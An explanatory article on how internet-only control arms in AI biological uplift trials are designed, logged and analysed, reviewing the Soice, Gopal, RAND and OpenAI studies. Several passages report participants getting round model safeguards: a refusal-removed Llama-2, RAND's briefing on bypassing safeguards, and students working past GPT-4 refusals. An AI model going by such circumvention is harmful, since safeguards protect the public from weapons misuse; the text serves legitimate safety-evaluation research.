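# Search and resource logs in the internet-only control arms of AI uplift trials

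## What a control arm's search log is meant to establish

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI model changes what people can do. Researchers recruit participants, often novices in a technical field, and randomly assign each one to one of two arms. The AI arm has an AI model, usually in addition to the internet, while the control arm, or internet-only arm, has the internet but no model. Both arms get the same task and the same amount of time, and graders score everyone by the same criteria. The difference between the two success rates is the estimate of what the model added. With enough participants, random assignment spreads prior skill and motivation about evenly across the arms, so a large difference is hard to attribute to anything except the model.

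Much of the interest in these trials is in biology and chemistry, where people worry that a model could bring someone with little training closer to a weapon. Researchers in these fields sometimes record how control-arm participants worked as well as how they scored. A search log is a time-stamped record of the queries a participant typed and the results they opened. A resource log records which pages, papers, videos, forums and databases a participant used, and for how long. The reasons for keeping these records are easiest to see in two 2023 exercises that had no control arm.

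### Two exercises without a control arm

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour exercise in a class at MIT. Non-scientists worked in three groups of three or four, each sharing one computer with access to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source chatbots, and asked the chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The answers included links to published papers and laboratory protocols. Each group reported what it had learned at the end of the hour, and the paper is based on those reports. It concluded that chatbots would make pandemic-capable agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified any.

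The paper describes its study as a qualitative classroom exercise without "detailed records". Students could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour, so a reader cannot check how much the search engines contributed without those records. No group used only a search engine.

In a second, more systematic exercise, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, gave 17 people from the Boston area one to three hours to find out how to obtain a dangerous virus. Some knew no biology; others were graduate students in synthetic biology. They questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, a model whose weights Meta had publicly released. One version kept its safeguards and mostly refused. Developers had tuned the other to stop refusing. The researchers privately wrote a checklist of the key information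 along several possible paths and marked the participants' chat logs against it. Nobody found all the key information for any path, though one person came very close. All but one participant found the version without refusals much more helpful.

Because every participant had a model, that comparison can measure the effect of refusals but not how much a model helps. Participants could also search the web for papers the models suggested, and one wrote that the models were mostly good as a starting point for these searches, since the papers they cited were often fake. When participants missed an item on the checklist, the team asked the unrestricted model about it and found each time that it could produce the answer. This is a fair test of what a model can supply to an expert. The equivalent test for the web would give the same expert a search engine, and that expert would probably do well,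 since the paper says that online resources and scientific publications contain enough information to map out several feasible ways.

An obvious objection to claims of AI uplift is that a search engine might have helped as much. 1a3orn, an anonymous blogger, made this objection in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a review of the biological-risk citations in one policy paper on open-source AI. A number of AI researchers shared the post, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. Under what 1a3orn called the "Principle of Substitution", anyone who claims that models add to the danger should have evidence that people could not easily get the same information from the internet, textbooks or videos. Under the "Blocker Principle", they should also have evidence that weapon-makers are held back by missing information rather than by materials,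 equipment or testing. 1a3orn applied the same standard to Anthropic's report that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours probing its models, asking whether those experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same knowledge online, and whether the comparison would come out the same for someone with biology textbooks or a subscription to academic journals.

One of the paper's authors, posting as "a g", acknowledged that the team had discussed a control group with Google search before the event and decided against it. a g conceded that such a group would have made the work substantially more rigorous, and that without it the paper could not support the claim that the open models of the day significantly increased the risk from non-experts. But a g rejected the idea that the public availability of information settles the question, arguing that models are useful mainly as cheap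 experts, whom a beginner can ask the questions a new laboratory member would ask a senior student. Gopal and colleagues had similarly argued that models make information easier to get, and that this changes behaviour even when every fact is available elsewhere.

If models mostly hand over information, control participants with a search engine should reach the same answers with some extra effort. If models work as tutors, some control participants should have the right paper open and still fail. An outcome score can show that the control arm did worse, but a record of what participants opened is needed to show whether they had the right paper.

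### Marginal uplift as a number

The control arm uses the internet because people already have it. Comparing a chatbot with nothing would credit it with everything a search engine can do. The trial needs to measure the counterfactual baseline, which is what the same kind of person would achieve without the AI model, using what is otherwise available. METR (2026), in a post on a laboratory trial run by the group Active Site, framed the question as whether novices could use AI to perform laboratory tasks "they could not otherwise perform". Test scores had not answered that question. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that result measures the model's answers and gives little indication of what a beginner can do with them at a bench.

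Marginal uplift is the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ or the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀, where *p*₁ is the success rate in the AI arm and *p*₀ is the success rate in the control arm, which estimates the baseline.

Suppose each arm has 100 people, and 60 succeed with the model and 40 without it. The difference is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 1.5. On a much harder task, 3 might succeed with the model and 2 without it. The ratio is still 1.5, but the difference is only one point, which could easily be luck. A reader told only that the model made success "50 per cent more likely" can't tell the two cases apart. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio is undefined, however small the difference.

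The risk ratio is the ratio of the two success rates. Many papers give an odds ratio instead, partly because the usual regression for yes-or-no outcomes produces one. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the odds ratio is [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)]. In the easier example the odds are 60 to 40 and 40 to 60, so the odds ratio is 2.25, compared with a risk ratio of 1.5. It would be a mistake to read that 2.25 as "more than twice as likely to succeed". In the harder example the odds ratio is about 1.52. The two measures nearly agree when success is rare in both arms, because dividing by the failures is then close to dividing by the whole arm.

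*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a 153-person laboratory trial in which success was rare in both arms. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI arm and 6.6 per cent of the internet arm completed the full workflow. Marginal uplift can be zero or negative, and here the estimate was −1.4 percentage points, with a risk ratio of 0.79 and an odds ratio of 0.78. The p-value was 0.759, so the result gives no good reason to think the arms differed in either direction.

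### Four claims inside "it is on the internet"

People who say that information "is on the internet" may mean any of four things:

1. The information exists online.
2. Some control finds it.
3. A typical control finds it in the time allowed.
4. The control recognises it and uses it correctly.

Suppose fifty people each have a broken washing machine and a free afternoon to fix it. The manufacturer's service manual may be online, but perhaps only a few of them would find it. Most might spend the afternoon on videos about other models. An owner who finds the manual can still misread the fault table and order the wrong part.

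Each claim needs its own evidence. Showing that the information exists requires no participants. A specialist can settle it in an afternoon of reading, which is roughly what Gopal and colleagues did with their private checklist. Whether at least one control finds the information depends heavily on how many people the trial recruited. If each control independently has a 5 per cent chance of finding a certain page, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will find it in an arm of 20, and a 95 per cent chance in an arm of 60. A report that one control located the page therefore means little without the size of the arm. Showing that a typical control finds the information requires the proportion who found it and the time they took. Showing that controls use it correctly requires a score at the critical step, which a participant must pass for the task to succeed, such as choosing the correct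 materials. A log showing that a participant opened the page is weak evidence of correct use.

Much of the 2023 dispute arose because people were defending different items on this list. Gopal and colleagues granted that the information exists but argued that models make it much easier to find and use. *Propaganda or Science* bases its substitution principle on information people can "easily access" elsewhere, which is closer to a claim about a typical person. Neither side had data on typical people, so they could keep disagreeing without contradicting each other.

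The right comparison also depends on the risk being argued. The typical control is the right one if the concern is that models raise the ability of ordinary novices. But if the concern is one unusually persistent person among the many who might try, a single control who completes the task using public sources is quite informative, even when the median control makes no progress.

### What the score leaves out

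The outcome score gives *p*₀ but doesn't show how it came about, and very different control arms can have the same *p*₀. Suppose, for simplicity, that nobody can succeed without finding one particular page. Then *p*₀ is the share of controls who find the page multiplied by the share of those who then use it correctly.

In two hypothetical trials, 20 per cent of controls and 50 per cent of the AI arm succeed, so marginal uplift is 30 points in both. In the first trial, a fifth of the controls find the page they need, and everyone who finds it uses it correctly. In the second, all the controls find the page but only a fifth use it correctly. Readers would need a search log to tell the two trials apart.

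An uplift result means different things depending on whether the controls found the page they needed. If most never found it, the model may have done little more than save people a search, and a better search engine, a helpful librarian or another week might close much of the gap. If every control had the page but most could not use it, more searching would not help, and the model's contribution looks more like tutoring. If the participants were experienced searchers, the control arm should do better in the trial where finding the page was the obstacle, so uplift should shrink there and barely change in the other trial. Participants with some laboratory training would probably have the opposite effect, reducing uplift mainly in the trial where using the page was the obstacle. These are inferences, because nobody randomised who found the page, and testing them properly takes more than reading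 a log.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for richer data on similar grounds. It recommends measuring success at several key points along a protocol, instead of running one yes-or-no test for uplift, and documenting how participants use the AI system. It emphasizes the participants with the model, but an account of how they passed a critical step is hard to interpret without a similar account for the controls, who may have passed the same step using a different source or chain of sources.

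None of this changes the randomised estimate. The 30 points are the effect of assigning people to one arm or the other, whatever the log later shows. But researchers can damage the estimate if they use the log to drop controls who barely searched or who secretly used a chatbot, because the remaining controls are no longer a random group and may be more diligent or more honest than the AI arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, takes the standard position from medicine that the main analysis should compare people by the arm they were assigned to, and that any adjustment for what they really used belongs in a secondary check. It also recommends activity logs or screen recordings to track that use, since AI tools are freely available and contamination of the controls is likely in online studies.

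According to the same paper, a sound randomized trial supports the conclusion that access to the model caused the difference in the people studied, over the period studied. The trial alone does not show how access caused the difference, or that the result holds in other populations. To study the mechanism, researchers need process measures or a design that tests it directly. A control arm's log is a process measure that can help with both the mechanism and other populations, which is the main reason for keeping one.

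### Naming the counterfactual in full

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. The paper reports that its framework has had neither systematic community review nor a pilot, so it is not yet a standard. It objects to the label "uplift" because the word presumes improvement, and suggests replacing "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the outcome, the population and the counterfactual. Its template for reporting a result adds the effect size with its confidence interval, the study period, and a warning about generalising further. It also asks researchers to specify and justify the control condition, which might be no tool, a placebo interface, an alternative tool or standard practice.

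"Internet only" does not fully specify a control arm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, notes that such an arm can be designed in many ways and that simulating an appropriate risk baseline may not be straightforward. Anthropic, for instance, has specified "2023 level online resources" to keep AI influence out of the control condition. 1a3orn has raised questions about textbooks and journal subscriptions, and choices about these can also change *p*₀.

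"The model raised success by 30 points" is an incomplete result. A fuller version of this invented example would say that assignment to a named model raised the share of biology undergraduates completing the task within one day from 20 to 50 per cent, compared with undergraduates who had the open web, no journal subscriptions and a search engine with its AI summaries switched off. The trial protocol can supply most of that wording, but it lists what the researchers permitted, and controls do not use everything they are allowed to use. If a trial gives 80 controls a university library login and the log shows that two of them used it, "internet plus journal access" is an accurate description of the rules but a poor description of the baseline.

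## How searches, page visits and sources are recorded

To learn what control participants used, researchers have to record it during the task or ask the participants afterwards, and every method misses something.

Take one owner of a broken washing machine, who has an hour to find out why it will not drain and which part to order. Four lines of the log might look like this:

| Time | Query | Result opened | Seconds in active window | Note written | Task step |
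|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:14 | washing machine not draining | Repair video | 212 | "Clean filter first" | Find the fault |
| 10:05:50 | none (link under the video) | Forum thread | 48 | none | Find the fault |
| 10:06:41 | service manual, with model number | Manufacturer's manual (PDF) | 1,140 | "Filter fine. Pump, p. 31" | Find the fault |
| 10:25:45 | drain pump, with model number | Parts seller's page | 95 | Part number | Choose the part |

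The owner seems to have found the fault with the manual open. The software recorded that the PDF was open for 1,140 seconds (nineteen minutes), but the owner may have spent twelve of those minutes kneeling behind the machine. The page number comes only from the note. If the search engine had displayed the answer in a preview, the owner could have read it without opening anything. The log also can't show whether the owner already knew that service manuals exist or learned it from the forum, and it would not record a phone call to a brother-in-law.

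No single instrument fills every column of that record. The main options compare as follows:

| Instrument | Captures | Misses | How it may change behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser history | Pages opened, and when | Reading time, other browsers, deleted entries | Little during the task, but people may delete entries before handing it over |
| Browser extension | Pages, timing, tab changes, often page content | Other programs and devices | People may switch browser or turn it off |
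| Network proxy | Traffic from every device connected through it | Usually the content of pages; phones on mobile data | People may save some searches for another connection |
| Activity monitor on a study device | Programs and windows in use, including PDF readers | Personal phones; which part of a document someone read | An unfamiliar, supervised machine may make people cautious |
| Screen recording | Everything on the screen, including previews, videos and PDF pages | Where the person looked; a second device | Very intrusive, so people may explore less |
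| Keystroke capture | Typed queries, including abandoned ones | Pasted text, clicks and reading | People may avoid typing anything embarrassing |
| Notes and citations | Sources the participant thought worth recording | Dead ends and forgotten sources | Taking notes uses time and may help people think |
| Exit survey | Prior knowledge, other devices, help from friends | Exact times and anything forgotten | Little, unless people expect the questions |
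| Think-aloud report | Reasons for trusting or rejecting a source | Anything done without comment | Talking slows people down and may prompt second thoughts |
| Direct observation | Handling of equipment, mistakes, conversations | Small text on a screen; private reasoning | People may take more care, and observers may help them |

### Recording software

Much of the evidence on web-tracking tools comes from studies of news reading and everyday browsing. Bosch and Revilla (2022), in *When survey science met web tracking*, divide them into apps that track a whole device, browser plug-ins that track browsing continuously, plug-ins that collect the browser's stored history, and proxies, which route a device's traffic through a server the researchers control. Each type works on different devices and browsers, so the choice of tool affects whom researchers can track and how well.

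*Improving the quality of individual-level online information tracking* (Adam, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2024) compares the tools by width and depth. Width is the range of sites and devices a tool covers, and depth is how much it records about each visit: the site's name, the full address, or the content on the page. Proxies are wide but usually record only the address. Extensions can record the content too because they copy the page as the browser displays it, but they can't record what someone does in another program. Screen recording does well on both measures, but Adam and colleagues rejected it as too intrusive and built WebTrack, an extension for Chrome and Firefox on desktop computers.

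An uplift trial needs detailed browsing records. A log of site names might show that a control participant spent twenty minutes on a video platform, but not whether they watched a lecture or a football match. With the full address, researchers can return to the page later, but it may have changed or disappeared. Adam and colleagues cite an earlier study that could not retrieve a quarter of its pages this way. Search results are even harder to recover, because a search engine may show different people different results for the same query.

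Researchers also choose which sites to record. An allow list covers only sites they have named in advance, whereas a deny list covers everything except named sites, such as banks. An allow list would be a poor choice for a control arm, because researchers keep the log largely to find sources that nobody expected.

Logs often miss participants' second devices. *Uncovering digital trace data biases* (Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues, 2025) found that commercial tracking panels in Spain, Portugal and Italy missed some of the devices or browsers of more than 70 per cent of participants. In its summary of the study, the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science recommends using survey answers to identify the missing devices. A trial can also keep phones out of the room, although this removes a tool that a real novice would have.

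Some participants never produce a log. Of 3,249 people who agreed to let WebTrack record their browsing, only 1,185, or about 36 per cent, registered a visit. In a trial, analysing only the people with logs would undo the randomisation. Study laptops with the software already installed prevent most of these missing logs.

Tracking tools often let people pause recording for privacy. The plug-in used by GESIS, a German social-science institute, has a private mode that logs that a visit happened, but not the site or its content. A similar mode would be useful in a trial because researchers could see how much data was missing and would not mistake a pause for inactivity.

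It is harder to establish whether people browse differently when they know software is recording them. For *How We Browse*, Lut, Wang and colleagues put a Chrome extension on the computers of 31 people for 14 days in 2019. It logged clicks, typing, tab changes and new pages, and sent a signal every five minutes while the browser was open so that the team could tell if someone had disabled it. Neither the amount of browsing nor the mix of sites differed significantly between the first week and the second, and only two people said they had changed their behaviour. This is weak evidence that recording doesn't affect browsing, because someone who avoided embarrassing sites for the whole fortnight would also show no change between the weeks, and ordinary browsing at home is very different from an afternoon of work that strangers will grade.

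### Asking people what they used

An exit survey is inexpensive and can cover what participants already knew, but it is much less reliable for measuring amounts, such as browsing time. Participants in Lut and colleagues' study estimated that they browsed for an average of 6.87 hours a day, while the browser extension recorded 146 minutes. About 25 of the 31 participants (80.6 per cent) overestimated, and the average error was 4.5 hours. The extension did not cover phones, but 77.4 per cent still overestimated after the team scaled down the estimates to allow for mobile browsing.

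The same people also named the kinds of site they used most, and 50.3 per cent of their answers matched the log. Lut and colleagues call this relatively accurate, which seems generous. Based on the percentages in the paper's table, about 46 per cent of the answers would still have matched if they had been shuffled among the participants. The figure is this high because most participants named search engines and entertainment sites, and most used them heavily.

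*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 66 comparisons of reported and logged media use from 44 studies. The correlation between the two was 0.38, so logged use accounted for only about 14 per cent (0.38 squared) of the variation in reported use. In 49 comparisons of averages, the reported figure was within 5 per cent of the logged one in only three, too high in 23 and too low in 23.

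Most of those comparisons concerned phones, and only two of the 66 concerned internet use as such. *How Long and What For?* (2021) tracked 923 Swiss internet users on phones and computers for at least 30 days and also found that they reported more time than the software recorded. Logs contain errors too, since some tools count background activity as use, but Parry and colleagues still consider them the better measure. Participants in an exit survey describe a single recent session, which they may remember better than a typical day, but relying on their answers without a log to check them against would be unwise.

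Notes and citations relate more directly to the task, but people tend to cite sources that look respectable. A control participant who learned something from a forum and then confirmed it in a journal paper will probably cite the paper. The citation list would then misrepresent how the participant reached the critical step, while a time-stamped log would show that they used the forum first.

A think-aloud report could also capture this, and it may be the best way to hear someone say "I remember this from school" as they make a choice. But people who explain a choice out loud sometimes notice that it is wrong. A trial can limit this effect by using the method equally in both arms, or by using it with a small separate group whose scores do not count.

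### Watching people at the bench

Recording software can't show how someone handles laboratory equipment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues for watching participants directly, based on a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day exercise in routine bacterial genetics. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five controls had the internet alone. Three people in the AI arm and one control finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, four people in the AI arm and three controls had finished, and a chemical test confirmed the intended product for three people in the AI arm and two controls. The paper acknowledges that the pilot was too small to show whether the model helped.

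The paper treats observation as equal in importance to success rates. While designing the study, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and voice, and it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A pass-or-fail score would have shown only the failure, and a chat log would have shown only a plausible instruction, but someone in the room could see that the instruction didn't match the equipment.

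The paper recommends that several observers independently record what participants do, without guessing at what they think or feel. For example, observers might count and classify the mistakes in each segment of the task. They also need fixed rules about when to step in. In the pilot, experts helped people who were stuck, and the paper warns readers not to treat the control arm's success as "a ground truth". That contamination would not show up in a search log, because a control participant who got a hint and then opened a page would appear to have solved the problem from the page.

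### Turning the records into data

Raw logs are long, with Lut and colleagues recording an average of 968 actions per person per day. Analysts usually group actions into sessions, starting a new one after a set period of inactivity. Lut and colleagues used 30 minutes and note that earlier studies used periods from 30 seconds upwards. Under the 30-minute rule, if a person opens a page, leaves for 25 minutes and comes back, those 25 minutes are counted as browsing.

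*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people combine language models with web search, used the same cutoff. Its median session with a search engine and no language model lasted almost two hours. A session that long could contain several critical steps, so a trial would do better to divide the log by task step, as in the last column of the washing-machine record.

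A page that reloads can produce several records of one visit, and the extra records should be removed. Repeated queries should be kept, because someone who types the same query six times in an hour is probably stuck, and an uplift trial needs that information. Gholami and colleagues had more than 200,000 search queries to sort, so they converted them to lower case, classified each distinct query once and copied the label back to every occurrence. This saved work without changing the counts.

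Pages then need sorting by resource type. Ready-made categories are often too coarse. For example, the scheme Lut and colleagues used put education, news, reference sites and search engines under a single heading. A biology trial would need at least journal papers, supplier pages, videos, forums and databases as categories, with written rules for awkward cases such as a training video on a supplier's website. Automated sorting also needs checking. Gholami and colleagues used a small language model to classify search queries and told it to choose "informational" if unsure, which will tend to inflate that category. *Variability of a job search indicator induced by operationalization decisions* examines how such processing choices can alter a measure built from browsing records.

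The usual check is to have two people sort the same pages independently and compare their answers. Simple agreement can mislead, because two coders who both label most pages "paper" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

*p*ₒ is the share of pages on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose both coders label 50 per cent of pages as papers, 20 per cent as supplier pages, 20 per cent as videos and 10 per cent as forums. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.34. If they agree on 85 per cent of pages, kappa is 0.51/0.66, or about 0.77, which most researchers would accept. If there are only two labels and both coders use the first for 90 per cent of pages, chance agreement rises to 0.82, and the same 85 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.17. These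 coders have shown almost no ability to pick out the rarer type of page, which may be the type that helped a control participant get past the critical step.

### Recording the AI arm as well

People with access to a language model still use search engines. Gholami and colleagues paid 308 American adults, recruited mostly through Facebook advertisements, up to $245 to keep a Chrome extension installed for three months. The extension saved page addresses, times, tab changes and full page content, so the team could reconstruct both search queries and chatbot conversations. Among the 187 participants who used language models, only about 8 per cent of browsing sessions involved one, and most of those also involved a search engine.

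Sessions that used both a search engine and a model covered an average of 20.8 different websites, compared with 17.1 for search-only sessions and just over six for model-only sessions. When the team compared sessions by the same person and adjusted for their length, the combined sessions covered only about two more sites than the search-only ones. The model-only sessions did not differ significantly from the search-only ones, so the raw averages do not establish that relying on a chatbot narrows what people read. Of the switches between the two kinds of tool where people did not go back, 60 per cent were from search to the model.

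Gholami and colleagues followed 4,394 people in a commercial panel who took up language models between August 2023 and January 2024. These people visited a wider range of websites afterwards, and their use of search engines rose briefly around the time they started. The researchers warn in their preliminary draft that people may turn to a model when they have a harder task, which would itself lead to more browsing. A randomised trial that logs both arms can avoid this problem.

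Suppose that 70 per cent of the control arm open a manual and few of them use it correctly. If 70 per cent of the AI arm also open it and most use it correctly, the model probably helped people use the manual. If hardly anyone in the AI arm opens it, the model may have given them the manual's contents directly. The control arm's log would look the same in both cases.

Both arms also need the same recording tools. If a trial records only the control arm's screens, any effect of being watched applies to that arm alone and becomes part of the uplift estimate.

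The AI arm's log should include the conversations with the model, but these may be incomplete. In the Los Alamos pilot, the AI arm was encouraged to use o1's "deep research" mode, in which the system searches the web itself. Those searches run on OpenAI's servers, so a browser extension would record the answer and its links but not the pages the system opened while searching.

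## RAND's planning teams and OpenAI's GPT-4 study, 2023–2024

Two studies published early in 2024 included the internet-only arm that Soice and colleagues' classroom exercise had lacked. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise run by RAND, an American research institute, in which small teams spent weeks planning a biological attack on paper. In OpenAI's study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), individuals had up to five hours to answer questions about creating a biological threat. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from a language model.

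Both studies tested models from 2023, so they are outdated as evidence of what AI can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described substantial advances since May 2024 in tests of biological weapons expertise, and RAND later published Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). The control arms are still worth studying because people have often cited the two results as proof that a search engine does as well as a model.

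### RAND's fifteen cells

RAND provided 27 of the 45 participants, and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity contractor, provided the other 18. They worked in "cells" of three and played malicious actors in one of four invented scenarios. Each of the twelve main cells was supposed to have a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone used to language models. In every scenario, one cell had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, labelled A for one cell and B for the other. RAND did not name the models. Members could work for up to 80 hours each over seven weeks, so a cell could spend up to 240 hours on its plan.

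All cells had to use English-language sources and could not use the dark web or print sources. A control cell could therefore read papers and databases online but not a printed biology textbook, one of the resources that 1a3orn thought a fair comparison should include. The report gives no rule on whether the internet-only cells could use public chatbots or AI answers in search results. Every cell, including the internet-only ones, received a two-page introduction to an AI assistant, with advice on getting around its safeguards.

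Four biology experts and four security experts scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) before meeting for two days. At the meeting, the expert with the lowest score explained it first, then the one with the highest, then the rest. Everyone then submitted a final score. A plan's "viability" was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, √(*b* × *o*). This penalises plans with uneven scores, so a plan scoring 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while one scoring 3 and 3 gets 3.0. Mouton and colleagues do not mention hiding from the experts which cells had a model.

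| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight cells with a model averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points below the four controls (p = 0.64). Model A's cells scored 0.12 points above the controls (p = 0.87) and model B's scored 0.56 below (p = 0.25). The biological and operational scores did not differ significantly either, and the experts rated no plan satisfactory.

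The report has no confidence intervals, but the twelve scores in the table are enough to calculate one. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of having a model runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The exercise therefore could not rule out an improvement of 0.8, which would be quite large against a control average of 3.52. Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about one point. However, an observed difference had to be roughly that large to reach significance, so the exercise would have missed a true effect of one point about half the time. They also estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large, though judging from the published scores, it would take one closer to sixteen times as large.

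There were only four control cells, so each makes up a quarter of the baseline. The internet-only cell in scenario 4 scored lowest of the four. It was also the only cell in the exercise to spend the first page of its plan disputing its scenario's premise, and the report suggests that it underperformed. If so, the results for that scenario overstate the benefit of model access, for reasons unrelated to what anyone could find online.

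Three extra cells all had access to a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked lowest and third-lowest of the fifteen. The third cell's members were highly skilled with language models but had no biological or operational background, and their plan scored 5.24, the highest of all. Mouton and colleagues concluded that team composition probably explained more of the variation than access to a model.

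Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tried a design that avoids part of this problem. One group planned without a model on the first day and revised the same plans with one on the second. Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of differences between them, but the revised plans also benefited from an extra day's work, and no group revised without a model to measure that benefit.

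### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were "students" who had taken at least one university biology course. The students' median age was 25, and OpenAI found them more educated and experienced than it had expected. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to the internet-only arm and 25 to an arm with the internet and GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours, but the median participant finished in about three, and only two of the hundred ran out of time.

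OpenAI described its control condition more fully than RAND did. Controls could use search engines, online databases, articles and whatever they already knew. Using any generative AI, including the AI features of search engines, disqualified them. The experts worked at a secure site, where staff took away their phones and a proctor watched their screens in person. The students' sessions also had live proctoring, but OpenAI describes the screen checks and confiscated phones only for the experts. The students used chatbots more than the experts did, about half of them every day, so contamination was more likely in the group with looser supervision.

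Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks and their marking schemes, with one task for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each task used a different agent so that the answers could not be joined into a single plan. An outside expert marked the answers without knowing whether a model had helped, a second expert confirmed the marks, and a model checked them. Accuracy, scored from 1 to 10, measured whether an answer included the key steps, and completeness measured whether it included the details needed to carry them out. Anyone who missed a preliminary step got no accuracy points for more advanced ones, so a participant could lose most of the marks by failing one critical step.

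On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than expert controls, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than student controls. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. The text gives no confidence intervals for these averages. OpenAI ran one-sided t-tests for each task, measure and group, then repeated the comparisons with a rank-based test. No difference was significant after it corrected for the number of tests. OpenAI also found no sign that GPT-4 saved time or made the tasks feel easier.

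Experts used a research-only GPT-4 trained to answer dangerous questions, while students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals. The study therefore can't establish that a model helps experts more than students, and OpenAI warned against strong comparisons between the groups. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a later trial in which OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to the internet, GPT-4o or a research-only GPT-4o. This design makes it possible to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals.

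The two studies also gave controls very different amounts of time. A model that mainly speeds up searching is unlikely to show a benefit when a team has 240 hours, and more likely to when one person has a few hours for five tasks. OpenAI listed its shorter sessions as one possible reason its conclusions differed from RAND's, along with its research-only model, larger sample, use of individuals and different scoring.

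### What the two teams recorded

Both teams collected records of how participants worked, but they published very little about the controls' searching.

| | RAND | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Records collected | "Activity logs", chats with the models, debriefs | Website searches, chats with GPT-4, background questions |
| Published on controls' searching | Nothing | Charts of the number of pages opened, and a general remark about query histories |
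| Types of source controls used | Not reported | Not reported |
| Link between pages opened and scores | Not reported | Not reported |

Mouton and colleagues report no search data for the internet-only cells. They mention collecting activity logs but discuss only the logs of conversations with models, and the internet-only cells had no access to models. All the participants they quote about their sources were in cells with a model.

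Those quotations show how people in the AI arm used the web. Model A often refused to answer detailed questions, and the cells using it went back to searching the web. One cell reported having more success with the internet, another said it had defaulted to Google, and a third used Google to confirm what the model told it. Much of these cells' work may therefore have closely resembled that of the control cells. The comparison is still a fair test of access to model A with its safeguards on, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model could have contributed if it had answered.

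RAND's report comes closest to showing how a team reached its plan in its account of the cell that scored 5.24. After reading the cell's chat logs and talking to its members, Mouton and colleagues attributed its biology score mainly to careful reading of the academic literature and said that its skill at getting around safeguards had not affected its performance. On this account, three people with no biology background produced a strong plan, by the standards of this exercise, mostly from published papers. However, the cell started late, and only four experts scored its plan, without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would put it at about 4.7, behind the best cell with model A. Because the cell had a model throughout, its success cannot show that a control cell would have found the same papers.

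OpenAI tracked website searches in both arms. It reported that students and experts opened fewer web pages per question when they had GPT-4, and took this as evidence that the model replaced some ordinary searching. For a given answer, a few people in the AI arm never used the model and a few used only the model. Participants with GPT-4 opened fewer pages but took about as long, so they probably spent much of the saved search time conversing with the model. Page counts don't measure the quality of the sources, so two excellent papers count the same as two useless forum threads.

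### What was already online

Both reports conclude that much of the relevant material was already on the internet, but they support this in different ways.

RAND's team read all the conversations with the models and picked out the answers it found most troubling, which it called "unfortunate outputs". It judged that these generally mirrored information readily available online, and cited public-health web pages and journals as examples. For one answer, the reference was a set of results from an academic search engine. The team's judgement was backed by a check that the information exists, which does not show that any of the four control cells found it. Searching is also much easier after a model has supplied the answer, because the searcher knows what to look for.

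Participants' comments suggest the same thing. A member of one cell with model A said they could "go into a paper and get 90 percent" of what they needed. This evidence is more direct because it comes from someone doing the task, but it is one cell's estimate of its own needs, and that cell's plan scored 2.87. The paper may have contained 90 per cent of what the cell needed, with the hard part in the remaining 10 per cent, or the cell may have misjudged what it needed.

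OpenAI had better evidence, because it looked at what participants had searched for. An informal reading of their query histories suggested that papers with step-by-step methods or troubleshooting advice were easier to find than the team had expected, even for quite dangerous agents. Later in the report, OpenAI generalizes this to say that such material is "just a quick internet search away". It does not say how many histories it examined, what proportion of participants found a useful paper, or how long they took. It also does not separate the controls from the participants who had GPT-4 and might have got a paper's title from it.

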